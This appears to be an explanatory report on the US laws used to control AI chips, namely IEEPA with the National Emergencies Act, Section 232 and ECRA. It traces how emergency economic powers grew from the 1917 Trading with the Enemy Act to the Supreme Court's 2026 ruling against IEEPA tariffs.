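# How emergency and national-security powers over AI hardware expand beyond their purpose

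## Which US powers control AI chips, and what is each one for?

The United States government controls trade in the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly through laws that Congress wrote for emergencies and national security. On January 14, 2026, President Donald Trump used one of those laws, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, to place a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), justifies the tariff by the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, stating that American factories fully manufacture only about 10% of the chips the country needs. Trump exempted chips for use in American data centers, startups, research, consumer products, civil industry and government, which are most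 of the uses an American buyer would have for them.

The president justified the exemptions by reasoning that imported AI chips speed up American AI work and help build a domestic technology supply chain, so taxing those uses would work against the duty's aim. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a Congressional Research Service legal briefing for Congress, left open whether any chip imported for domestic use would be subject to the duty at all. The case raises an old question about whether officials keep to the purpose for which Congress granted an emergency or national-security power. Answering it requires knowing what purpose Congress wrote into the law and who checks that officials keep to it.

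### Why chips are easy to control

Governments can most easily control products that few companies make and that must cross a border to reach buyers. AI chips meet both conditions. A handful of companies design the most capable ones, and the best known are the American companies Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Intel. Factories in Taiwan do most of the fabrication, the stage at which machines build circuits onto silicon wafers. Chips designed by a California company therefore usually reach American data centers as imports, while those sold to customers elsewhere in Asia may never enter the United States.

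US law can still reach that second chip. The Commerce Department may control a foreign-made product if it contains more than a *de minimis* (very small) amount of US content. The export control statute, in the U.S. Code title *War and National Defense* (2021), covers software and technical information as well as goods. It also covers "reexports", which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users inside a single foreign country. Since advanced chips depend on American designs, software and manufacturing tools at many stages of production, few of them fall wholly outside US jurisdiction.

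The United States also depends on foreign suppliers. The commerce secretary found in December 2025 that the country consumes roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but cannot make enough of them, or of certain tools such as advanced lithography and etching machines, to meet its own demand. Import tariffs are a response to this dependence, while export controls use the leverage that the same supply chain gives Washington over foreign buyers.

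### The three powers side by side

The US controls AI chips mainly through three laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers dealings with foreign countries and their nationals during a national emergency, and it works together with the National Emergencies Act (NEA). Section 232 covers imports. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers ECRA.

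| | IEEPA, with the NEA | Section 232 | ECRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated purpose** | To deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | To keep imports from threatening to impair national security | To keep exports from adding to other countries' "military potential" at a cost to US security; also foreign policy |
| **Trigger** | The president declares a national emergency | The commerce secretary investigates and finds a threat, and the president agrees | BIS puts an item, user or end use on a control list, or issues a license rule |
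| **Permitted action** | Block, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreigner has an interest; no tariffs | "Adjust the imports" of the product and its derivatives, including by tariff | Require, condition, refuse or revoke export licenses |
| **Duration** | One year, renewable without limit | As long as the president chooses | Until BIS changes the rule |
| **Review** | Congress, by a law ending the emergency; courts, on whether the act allows the measure | Courts, usually with deference; Congress, by ordinary legislation | Congress, through notices and annual reports; no ordinary court review |

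### Emergency powers: IEEPA and the NEA

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 as an offshoot of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law that presidents had come to use in peacetime. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) describes IEEPA as an attempt to limit the emergency economic powers that Congress had given presidents under the older law.

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) and the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) set the procedure. The president declares an emergency, sends the declaration to Congress, publishes it and names the legal provisions under which the government will act. The threat must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States and endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy. No department has to investigate beforehand. The president is supposed to consult Congress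 "in every possible instance" before acting. The president must then immediately send Congress a report explaining why the circumstances amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat and why the chosen measures are necessary, followed by further reports at least every six months.

While the emergency is in force, the president may investigate, block, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could, for example, ban a chip company's sale or freeze its customer's assets. Congress exempted a few things, including personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, informational materials such as films and books, and ordinary travel. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that these powers don't authorize tariffs either.

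IEEPA has an unusually direct limit on what its powers can be used for. They "may not be exercised for any other purpose" than dealing with the declared threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. But the president writes the declaration, and its wording determines how much the limit restrains presidential action. Because the law includes threats to the economy, a president can describe a threat broadly enough to cover many measures.

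An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president gives notice, within the preceding 90 days, that it will continue. The president can renew it any number of times, and some experts cited by Casey and colleagues consider the yearly decision a formality. Congress can also end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president must sign the resolution or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider such a vote. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review the declaration of an emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts, in a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, wrote that on this view only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. Courts can still decide whether IEEPA allows a particular measure, and the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs because IEEPA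 did not authorize them.

### Import powers: Section 232

Under Section 232 of the U.S. Congress' *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (1962), the Commerce Department has to make a finding before the president can act. Any department head or interested party can request an investigation, and the commerce secretary can open one unprompted. The secretary consults the secretary of defense, holds public hearings if appropriate, and has 270 days to report whether a product is being imported "in such quantities or under such circumstances" as to threaten national security. If the report finds a threat, the president has 90 days to agree or disagree and decide the "nature and duration" of any response, then 15 days to put it into effect. Congress must receive written reasons within 30 days of the decision.

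In the chip case, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in April 2025 and reported on December 22. The president acted 23 days later, and the duty took effect the next day. Outsiders had little chance to check the finding. Congress required the secretary to publish the unclassified parts of such a report, apart from companies' confidential information, but set no deadline. In late March 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no public copy.

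The key phrase in Section 232 is "adjust the imports". In 1976 the Supreme Court read the phrase to cover license fees on imports, and in its 2026 ruling the Court treated Section 232 as authorizing duties. The law also lets the president negotiate with foreign governments, so long as the agreement restricts trade in the product that causes the threat. If no agreement comes within 180 days, or if the agreement fails to remove the threat, the president must take whatever other steps seem necessary or publish the reasons for taking none.

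Congress set no maximum rate or expiry date for Section 232 tariffs, so the chip duty continues until the president reduces, changes or ends it. Under the Federal Register text, the commerce secretary had to report by July 1, 2026 on the market for data-center chips and must tell the president of any sign that the tariff is no longer necessary, but neither duty ends the tariff automatically. Congress has a special procedure for canceling Section 232 measures on petroleum but none for other goods, so undoing a chip tariff would take ordinary legislation. Courts have traditionally shown presidents some deference on tariff laws, though the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* may weaken that deference. Semiconductors were one of about a dozen kinds of goods under Section 232 duties in September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to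 Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*, and the administration had opened investigations into six more.

It is hard to judge whether a tariff serves the purpose of Section 232, because Congress defined national security to include economic concerns. Officials must consider the production that national defense requires and the capacity of domestic industry to supply it. They must also recognize "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation" to its security. Where foreign goods displace American ones, they must take into account unemployment, lost skills, lost investment and falling government revenue. A tariff meant to rebuild a chip industry and its jobs can fit these criteria, so showing that a tariff has an economic aim is not enough to show that it falls outside the law.

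The listed economic harms still count only when excessive imports cause them and they weaken the economy in a way that may impair national security. A fall in government revenue is one possible symptom of that weakening, but Congress did not name raising new revenue for its own sake as a goal.

### Export powers: ECRA

Until 2018, the rules on dual-use exports rested on IEEPA, and so on a declared emergency. Congress then gave them a permanent legal basis of their own in ECRA. The act's policy is to restrict exports "only to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of the effect on the economy. The controls are mainly meant for items that would make a significant contribution to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. Their purposes also include preventing weapons proliferation, preserving the American military's qualitative lead, strengthening the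 defense industrial base and protecting human rights.

ECRA also takes commerce into account. Congress declared that national security depends on American leadership in science and manufacturing, that this leadership requires American companies to compete in global markets, and that officials must keep evaluating how controls affect it. Officials can cite this clause when they loosen a control, arguing that lost sales would weaken American firms. A business argument for granting a license is therefore not automatically outside ECRA's purpose, just as an economic argument is not automatically outside Section 232's. Congress did add that officials may use the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the policy statement, but objectives this varied will often conflict.

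BIS can restrict chip exports without an emergency or a formal investigation. It sets the technical characteristics that make a chip a controlled item and specifies which destinations require a license. BIS reviews license applications with other departments, such as Defense and State, under a published policy that may range from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It can attach conditions to a license and later suspend or revoke it. It can also restrict sales to particular foreign companies or directly notify a single exporter that it now needs a license. Congress barred any fee in connection with a license application, and that ban has become important in the dispute over AI chip sales to China.

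A control lasts until BIS changes it, and outside review is limited. Congress exempted most ECRA functions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require federal agencies to invite public comment on new rules and that let affected parties challenge those rules in court. A company facing a civil penalty still gets a hearing, but one that thinks a chip rule no longer fits its military rationale has no ordinary way to challenge it in court. It would have to rely on narrower arguments, for example that the rule violates the Constitution. Congress gets advance notice of changes to the regulations, with an explanation of their intent, and an annual report on how well the controls address threats and how they affect American technological leadership.

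### Telling scope growth from a change of goal

Critics often complain that these laws have expanded, which can mean two things. *Scope growth* happens when a power reaches more goods, people or places while serving the same stated aim. A *change of goal* happens when officials use a power for an aim other than the one that justified it, such as revenue or bargaining. The difference is whether the use still fits the reasons Congress granted the power. This is separate from whether the use is good policy, since scope growth can be excessive or expensive and a change of goal can produce results that many people like. A single measure can involve both.

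Since officials seldom announce a change of goal, an observer has to infer it from the measure itself. Three checks help:

- Does the measure address the finding, meaning the formal determination of a threat that unlocked the power?
- Do its exemptions fit the finding?
- Would it end if the threat ended?

Under Section 232, the commerce secretary makes the finding. Under IEEPA, the finding is the threat the president described in the declaration. ECRA doesn't require such a finding for each BIS rule, so the nearest equivalent is the rationale BIS publishes, which readers can compare with the policy Congress set.

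To see how the checks work, suppose the commerce secretary finds that the armed forces import nearly all the optical glass in their gunsights, and that losing one overseas supplier would leave them short within months. The president puts a 30% duty on optical glass. Importers respond by bringing in finished lenses, and a year later the president extends the duty to lenses. The extension covers new goods but addresses the same shortage, because imported lenses leave the armed forces as dependent as imported glass did. An exemption for rare types of glass that no American plant can yet produce would fit the finding, because taxing them would raise costs without increasing supply. If the president also commits to drop the duty once domestic plants can meet military needs, the measure passes all three checks, and the extension is scope growth.

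In a different version of this example, the president waives the duty for any country that agrees to buy American soybeans. The waiver does nothing about gunsights, and the supplier that caused the concern may qualify. American glassworks later open and cover the military's needs, but the duty stays because the Treasury has come to rely on the money. The goal has changed, because the exemptions now depend on farm exports and the duty has outlasted the threat, even though the proclamation may still cite the original finding word for word.

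A waiver for foreign companies that build glassworks in the United States would also be a bargain. It would pass the test that the soybean deal fails, because what the government asks for in return bears directly on the shortage.

The checks can mislead. An exemption may fit the finding badly because of careless drafting or lobbying rather than a new goal. A president who mainly wants revenue may choose a duty that also reduces dependence. And all three checks assume the finding is accurate, so if the secretary had exaggerated the glass shortage, a well-designed duty would still pass them.

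## How did emergency economic powers grow from 1917 to 2025?

Congress wrote IEEPA's limits after sixty years under the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA). In those years presidents used a law on trade with wartime enemies to close American banks, regulate gold, restrict companies' investments abroad and tax imports from allies. Congress approved some of these uses, beforehand or afterward, and let most of the others stand.

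### A wartime law in peacetime, 1917–1971

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Casey and colleagues count it among 22 laws of 1916 and 1917 that gave President Woodrow Wilson control over private property for the war effort. Most of the act dealt with enemies, a term that covered companies of any nationality doing business in enemy territory. But Section 5(b) let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign exchange, exports of gold and silver, and transfers of credit or property between the United States and any foreign country, friendly or not. Congress excluded credit dealings wholly inside the United States. It ended many of the war powers in 1921 but kept TWEA because the government still held a large amount of foreign property it had taken into custody.

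On March 6, 1933, two days after taking office, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for four days to stop a banking panic, using the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA). His legal basis was weak because the country was at peace and most of the suspended transactions were domestic. His proclamation cited the law only as the "Act of October 6, 1917". Herbert Hoover had considered the same step before leaving office, and his attorney general had warned that only a "shoe string" of legal authority supported it.

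Congress supplied the missing authority on March 9 by passing the Emergency Banking Relief Act. House members debated the bill for 38 minutes without copies, relying on a draft that the Speaker read aloud, and the Senate passed it the same evening. The act let the president use Section 5(b) in wartime "or during any other period of national emergency declared by the President". It did not define an emergency or set an end date for one.

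The new authority outlasted the banking panic. By January 1934 Roosevelt was regulating every transaction in foreign exchange, and in 1941 he used his emergency authority to control consumer credit. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress added a power to "vest" foreign property, or take permanent ownership of it. Dwight Eisenhower in 1960 and John F. Kennedy in 1962 still cited Roosevelt's 1933 emergency when they revised the rules on hoarding and exporting gold.

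Harry Truman declared another long-lived emergency on December 16, 1950, during the Korean War, and used TWEA to impose sanctions on North Korea and China. Later presidents relied on the same declaration for sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia. On January 1, 1968, 17 years after the declaration, Lyndon Johnson used it for a different purpose, to limit how much American companies could invest directly in other countries. Britain had recently devalued the pound, and Johnson wanted to improve the US balance of payments, the record of money flowing into and out of the country.

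Richard Nixon declared an emergency that matched his purpose. On August 15, 1971, he ended the conversion of dollars into gold, declared a national emergency, and placed a 10% surcharge on all dutiable imports. He told the public that exchange rates were unfair to American products and that the tax would end when the unfairness did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)* (2025), some observers saw the surcharge as a way to press Japan and West Germany to raise the value of their currencies. Robert Hormats, an economist on the National Security Council staff, argued for using it only as a lever to secure revaluations. Paul Volcker, then a senior Treasury official, believed that Nixon saw it both as an essential negotiating tactic and as a way to attract public support. The ten largest economies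 reached a currency agreement on December 18, and Nixon removed the surcharge two days later.

Nixon's proclamation did not name TWEA because its drafters wanted to avoid the embarrassment of invoking an enemy-trade law against allies, but they worded it so that the government could rely on the law later. The government did so when importers sued. In *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975), the US Court of Customs and Patent Appeals held that the power to "regulate" importation during an emergency could include imposing a duty. It upheld the surcharge partly because the measure bore an "eminently reasonable relationship" to the emergency Nixon had declared. An observer looking for a change of goal would similarly compare the measure with the threat.

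### What Congress meant to fix in 1976 and 1977

By the mid-1970s, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, Congress was more willing to check presidents. The Senate set up a bipartisan special committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias to review the emergency powers Congress had given presidents. The committee found that the United States had technically been in a state of emergency since March 9, 1933, and Mathias observed that most Americans had lived their whole lives under emergency government. Four declarations, from 1933, 1950, 1970 and 1971, were still in force, and at least 470 significant emergency statutes had no time limit.

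A House committee then examined TWEA and made four complaints. Presidents did not have to consult Congress or report to it. An emergency had no time limit, and Congress had no procedure for ending one. The law put no limits on the economic powers or on the circumstances that justified them. Lastly, presidents had rarely used the powers for anything related to the declared emergency. The House and Senate reports gave examples of this change of goal, including Johnson's investment limits and an export measure by Gerald Ford.

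In its report on the 1977 bill, the House committee wrote that emergencies "are by their nature rare and brief" and should not be equated with normal ongoing problems. It said a president should declare one only for a specific set of circumstances, use the powers for no other purpose and end the emergency when those circumstances pass. This is a standard for judging what followed, although Congress did not put the words "rare and brief" into the law.

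Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which ended the existing emergencies as of September 1978 and set up a system of notices, yearly renewals and votes on ending emergencies. The act exempted measures under Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), because much of American sanctions policy depended on them and the drafters needed more time. In 1977 Congress returned TWEA to wartime use, moved some export powers into the ordinary export statute, and wrote the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to cover peacetime emergencies.

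Under IEEPA, presidents could no longer take ownership of foreign property, seize records or regulate purely domestic transactions, as they could under TWEA. Fred Bergsten, an assistant treasury secretary, praised the law's phrase "unusual and extraordinary threat" because it would reserve the powers for true emergencies.

But the reformers did not define "national emergency" or "unusual and extraordinary threat". They also copied TWEA's central grant of power almost word for word, including the words about regulating importation that the *Yoshida* court had read as permission for a duty. Andreas Lowenfeld, a scholar of international economic law, had told Congress that he found the court's reasoning "thin" and had recommended new wording. Congress also let presidents keep using TWEA for existing embargoes against Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia, as long as they renewed the measures.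 According to a House report, the aim was to improve future use of the powers "rather than remedying past abuses".

### How many emergencies, and for how long?

Presidents have often declared emergencies under IEEPA. Casey and colleagues counted 67 declarations by March 2022, of which 37 were still in force. The totals rose to 69 declared and 39 in force by January 2024, and to 77 and 46 by September 2025. Most of the eight emergencies added after January 2024 date from 2025, and several were the basis for the tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down.

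The number of IEEPA declarations has kept rising since September 2025. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists every emergency under the National Emergencies Act, whether or not it involves IEEPA. The June 2026 edition of its *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* has 91 entries, a few of which are orders that modified earlier emergencies. The list includes two IEEPA declarations from January 2026, one about Venezuelan oil revenue and one about Cuba. On August 26, the White House issued *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which also invokes IEEPA. Adding these three to the September 2025 count gives at least 80.

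The number of declared emergencies overstates the growth of these powers in one respect. Under TWEA, presidents declared four emergencies in about four decades and reused them, so a single declaration could support dozens of unrelated orders. IEEPA requires a new declaration for each independent use, so a president who follows the law declares more emergencies than one who stretches an old declaration. The long list of emergencies is therefore partly a sign that the 1977 reform worked as its drafters intended.

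IEEPA emergencies last nearly nine years on average, according to Casey and colleagues. Their 2025 figures show that the average rose from four years for emergencies declared in the 1980s to 12 for those from the 1990s and 16 for those from the 2000s. The later ones have had less time to run, so age alone does not explain the rise. But the 1980s average rests on only a handful of emergencies, two of them short stopgaps for export rules. Over a four-year term, presidents have on average declared six IEEPA emergencies and ended two.

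Sanctions account for much of the average length of emergencies, which falls to three years when those declared to impose sanctions are excluded. Ending a sanctions emergency usually also ends the authority to keep the target's assets frozen, which gives presidents a strong reason to renew the emergency even after the original crisis is over. Congress could remove this incentive by creating a way to keep assets frozen without an emergency.

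Jimmy Carter declared the first IEEPA emergency, over Iran, in November 1979 after Iranian militants took American embassy staff hostage. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. By the 2020s, its main legal use was to help settle disputes over the former shah's property. The latest renewal is the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated November 3, 2026. Trump's stated reasons were that relations with Iran were still not normal and that work on the 1981 agreements was continuing. Both may be true, but they describe the kind of long-running diplomatic problem that the House committee wanted, in its 1977 report, to keep separate from emergencies.

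Presidents can also be careless about renewal. The president extended a separate Iran emergency for one year on January 13, 2017, but the next renewal notice did not come until March 12, 2018. According to the Brennan Center, the emergency technically lapsed for two months. An emergency that Trump declared in 2020 over the foreign supply of electrical grid equipment seems never to have been formally ended or renewed before he declared the new one in 2026.

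### From countries to people and themes

Early IEEPA emergencies targeted foreign governments. Carter froze the property of the Iranian state in 1979, and in April 1980 he extended the measures to nearly all economic dealings with the country. Ronald Reagan prohibited trade with Nicaragua in May 1985 and restricted dealings with the South African government that September. The declarations were short and named a country or a government's conduct.

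George H. W. Bush declared the first emergency not tied to a particular country in November 1990, over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. His successors declared others over terrorism (2001), transnational criminal organizations (2011), "malicious cyber-enabled activities" (2015), human rights abuse and corruption (2017) and foreign interference in US elections (2018). These emergencies can last indefinitely, because there will always be some cybercrime or corruption somewhere. They also let a president act against hackers in a new country without declaring another emergency.

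The targets changed as well. In 1995 Bill Clinton blocked the property of listed "foreign persons" involved in drug trafficking centered in Colombia. In 2001 George W. Bush used a similar order against people who threatened peace efforts in the western Balkans but left out the word "foreign", so officials could block the assets of people in the United States, including citizens. Several later orders follow the same model. Trump used IEEPA in 2020 against certain people associated with the International Criminal Court and declared another emergency about the court in 2025.

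Sanctions can be narrower when they target individuals instead of states. In the 1990s the United Nations Security Council began to target political and economic elites, which some scholars attribute to concern about the harm broad embargoes did to ordinary people. Freezing a general's bank account does less damage to the public than banning a country's trade. But people on a sanctions list have weaker safeguards than governments, which can usually defend themselves through diplomacy or retaliation. A listed person mostly has to ask the officials who did the listing, or a court, for relief.

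Congress had also meant to keep IEEPA out of the domestic economy by limiting it to property in which a foreigner has an interest. But courts have read "interest" to include any interest, direct or indirect. As supply chains and finance spread across borders, few large transactions lacked a foreign connection. Casey and colleagues quote a legal commentator who called the exemption for domestic dealings "a limitation without substance".

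### How emergency law kept export controls alive

The United States controlled dual-use exports under the Export Administration Act, a temporary statute that Congress had to keep renewing. When Congress let it expire, presidents used emergency law to keep the same rules in force. This was the most important use of emergency economic powers for chips, and it had little to do with any particular crisis.

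Between 1972 and 1976, Nixon and Ford used the Trading with the Enemy Act to control sensitive technology. The House and Senate committees singled out Ford's 1976 order, which based these controls on the emergency Nixon had declared in 1971 over the balance of payments.

After 1977 presidents could no longer take that shortcut, because they needed an emergency that fitted the purpose. Reagan declared one when the act expired in October 1983, calling unrestricted foreign access to American commercial goods and technology an unusual and extraordinary threat now that the law had lapsed. The dates in the Brennan Center's list show how often his successors did the same.

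| President | Emergency declared | Ended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | October 1983 | December 1983 | 2 months |
| Reagan | March 1984 | July 1985 | 15 months |
| George H. W. Bush | September 1990 | September 1993 | 3 years |
| Clinton, in two successive orders | June 1994 | April 2001 | 6 years 9 months |
| George W. Bush | August 2001 | Still renewed in August 2025 | 17 years by the time ECRA passed |

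Together these emergencies were in force for about 28 of the 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018. During those emergencies, the rules for exporting a controlled computer or machine tool depended on a declared national emergency. Congress had approved the rules, and each president's order said that they should continue in full force.

Courts mostly let presidents use IEEPA to keep the expired export act's rules in force, but did not reliably let them add to what Congress had already authorized. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for attempting to violate the export rules, even though the expired act had not expressly made attempts a crime. In 2005 a district judge reached the opposite result on conspiracy, holding that the president could not use IEEPA to reissue provisions that neither IEEPA nor the export act had contained when IEEPA was passed. In 2003 the appeals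 court in Washington, D.C. allowed the government to keep license information secret under the expired act, since Congress had known about the practice and accepted it. The same court ruled in 2010 that a president could not use IEEPA to decide which court hears an appeal.

Congress ended most of this dependence on emergency powers through ECRA in August 2018. But it kept three sections of the old act and instructed the president to carry them out with IEEPA powers. As a result, the emergency declared because the old act had expired was still in force in August 2025, seven years after Congress replaced the act.

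The episode supports both a defense and a criticism of emergency powers. A defender can say that presidents kept weapons-related technology under control when Congress failed to finish its work, and did not use the lapse to invent a new policy. But the threat they declared was largely a gap in American legislation, which Congress could have closed with a vote. Because the rules stayed in force anyway, legislators had less reason to act quickly.

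### Technology orders since 2019

From 2019, presidents used IEEPA to regulate technology directly, mostly with China in mind. On May 15, 2019, Trump declared an emergency over "foreign adversaries" who exploit weaknesses in information and communications equipment and services. The order lets officials prohibit transactions that pose an undue risk of sabotage or subversion to such technology in the United States. Earlier sanctions had usually named a person or a state, but this order covered a category of purchases, so an American phone company could be barred from buying a foreign-made switch even if its manufacturer was not on a sanctions list.

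Trump extended the supply-chain emergency in August 2020 to two Chinese apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. TikTok and users of the apps sued, and three district courts blocked the bans before they could take full effect. The judges in the two TikTok cases relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The government argued that it was only regulating business deals with the app's owner, but the judges found that the purpose and effect were to stop Americans from using TikTok. The WeChat judge relied on the First Amendment and thought the government could have taken narrower steps, such as barring the app from official devices. Joe Biden withdrew the bans in June 2021 but kept the underlying emergency, which Trump renewed in May 2026. The exemption that protected TikTok would do little for a chip company, because processors are not informational materials.

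On January 19, 2021, the day before leaving office, Trump used the 2015 cyber emergency to direct the Commerce Department to draft rules for cloud computing companies, which rent out computers in their data centers. The rules would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers to hide their location. This requirement also matters for AI hardware, because a foreign developer who rents chips in Virginia never takes delivery of them, so controls on shipping chips do not apply. Biden built on the 2021 order in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for providers to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the cyber emergency remains in force.

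Biden declared a new emergency on August 9, 2023, over efforts by "countries of concern" to advance in sensitive technologies. He ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The reasoning was that investors bring expertise and contacts as well as money, and these can help a rival's military even when no controlled product crosses a border. Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025.

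Biden's 2023 order, like Johnson's 1968 controls, restricted American investment abroad under emergency law. Johnson relied on an emergency declared over Korea, though his aim was to protect the dollar. Biden declared an emergency about the technologies whose funding he was restricting. The comparison shows that since the 1977 reform, a president has had powers as broad as before but has had to explain how the restrictions relate to the emergency.

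Trump took the same approach to the electrical grid in August 2026. The energy secretary may prohibit transactions with foreign entities that officials consider national security risks, according to *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency Regarding the Electrical Grid* (Willrich, 2026).

### Did Congress want this?

Congress has often told presidents to use IEEPA, which gives the act's supporters a good reply to the charge that presidents took these powers for themselves. In 1986 Congress directed Reagan to help Haiti recover assets that the former dictator Jean-Claude Duvalier had allegedly stolen, and it waived the need for a declared emergency. It has passed sanctions laws in this form ever since, including measures on Ukraine in 2014 and Nicaragua in 2018. In 2017 it said officials should continue to enforce a 2005 presidential order against people who spread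 weapons of mass destruction.

Congress has also enlarged the act. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Attorney General John Ashcroft asked for authority to seize terrorists' assets, not just freeze them. Congress restored a limited version of the ownership power it had removed in 1977, for use when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. Bush used it in March 2003 to take over Iraqi state property for reconstruction, apparently the only time any president has. Several later bills to put time limits on national emergencies explicitly exempted IEEPA.

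This is strong evidence that Congress supported export controls and sanctions on named governments and their supporters, but weaker evidence that it endorsed emergency powers in general. A law ordering sanctions on Nicaraguan officials doesn't show much about whether Congress wanted emergency rules for cloud companies. Silence is an even weaker sign of approval, because the veto makes it so hard for Congress to end an emergency. No member introduced a resolution to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023, and the five introduced that year all failed. By September 2025 members had introduced 11, so some had stopped treating renewal as routine.

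Presidents have also used IEEPA to act before Congress could. When Reagan restricted dealings with South Africa in September 1985, a sanctions bill he opposed was moving quickly through both chambers. Reporters noted at the time that his order was substantially similar to the bill. Reagan may have believed, as he said, that the order would do less harm to Black South Africans, but it also let him decide the terms. Congress enacted its own sanctions a year later.

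Harold Maier, a legal scholar, told the House committee in 1977 that Congress had turned an emergency provision into a general grant of lawmaking power by approving broad presidential readings of TWEA after the fact, openly or by silence. On this account, congressional approval does not answer the complaint about growth, because the powers grew through that approval. Benn Steil, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a harsher criticism in *What is an “International Emergency,” and Who Gets to Decide?*, arguing that IEEPA has let the president claim "dangerously excessive powers" over the American economy. His main evidence is the growing number of active emergencies and the tariffs of 2025, so his criticism applies less to the sanctions that Congress itself ordered.

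### Scope growth or change of goal?

Comparing each measure with the emergency behind it separates the two kinds of expansion fairly well for TWEA, and less well for IEEPA.

| Measure | Emergency behind it | What the measure was for | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia | Korean War, 1950 | Cold War pressure on communist governments | Scope growth |
| Limits on American investment abroad, 1968 | Korean War, 1950 | Balance of payments | Change of goal |
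| Import surcharge, 1971 | Balance of payments, 1971 | Revaluation of foreign currencies | Scope growth |
| Export controls, 1976 | Balance of payments, 1971 | Keeping expired export rules in force | Change of goal |
| Export controls, 1983–2018 | Foreign access to US technology | Keeping expired export rules in force | Scope growth |
| Technology orders, 2019–2023 | Supply-chain, cyber and investment threats | Reducing those threats | Scope growth |

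Nixon and Carter each traded an emergency measure for a solution to the threat he had declared. Nixon used the 1971 import surcharge to get trading partners to change their exchange rates, which he had named as the problem, and he dropped it once they agreed. The surcharge is the hardest case to judge because bargaining is often a sign that the goal has changed. Carter used frozen Iranian assets to help free the hostages whose capture had caused the emergency. The final settlement returned $2.8 billion to Iran and sent $5.1 billion to repay American bank loans.

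Export controls are unusual among the IEEPA measures because every president from Reagan on kept the same aim, though none was responding to an emergency in the sense of the 1977 report. When emergency powers expand in this way, they mostly become part of ordinary government. The technology orders may do the same, because competition with China over chips and AI has no obvious end.

The table also makes IEEPA look better than it should. Under TWEA, a president with a new goal relied on an old emergency, and anyone could see the mismatch by comparing the two documents. Under IEEPA, the president drafts a new declaration to go with the measure, so the paperwork rarely shows a mismatch, even when the president has another motive. In May 2019, Trump threatened to use IEEPA to impose a tariff on all Mexican goods, starting at 5% and rising each month until Mexico acted on illegal migration. He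 suspended the plan on June 7, when the two governments reached an agreement on migration, and never had to issue a declaration. If he had, he could have named migration as the threat, and the tariff would have matched it on paper.

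## What did the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling stop?

Trump threatened Mexico with IEEPA tariffs in 2019 but did not impose them. In February 2025 he declared emergencies and announced IEEPA tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, and in April he extended the tariffs to almost every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government has since refunded most of the tariff money, but Trump has used other laws to tax most imports again.

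### The tariffs of 2025

The first emergency concerned illegal drugs entering from Canada, Mexico and China, which Trump said had caused a public health crisis. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, he put a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a 10% duty on most Chinese goods, and doubled the Chinese rate a month later. The second emergency, declared on April 2, concerned "large and persistent" trade deficits, which Trump blamed for hollowing out American manufacturing. He responded with what he called reciprocal tariffs of at least 10% on all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of them.

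Less than a week after announcing the reciprocal tariffs, Trump raised the one on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day he raised it to 125%. Adding the drug-trafficking tariff brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145%. Later in the year he exempted beef, coffee, tea, fruit and some fertilizers. He also used IEEPA to impose tariffs on Brazil and India under separate emergency declarations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). US Customs and Border Protection estimated that it had collected $166 billion in IEEPA tariffs by the time of the ruling.

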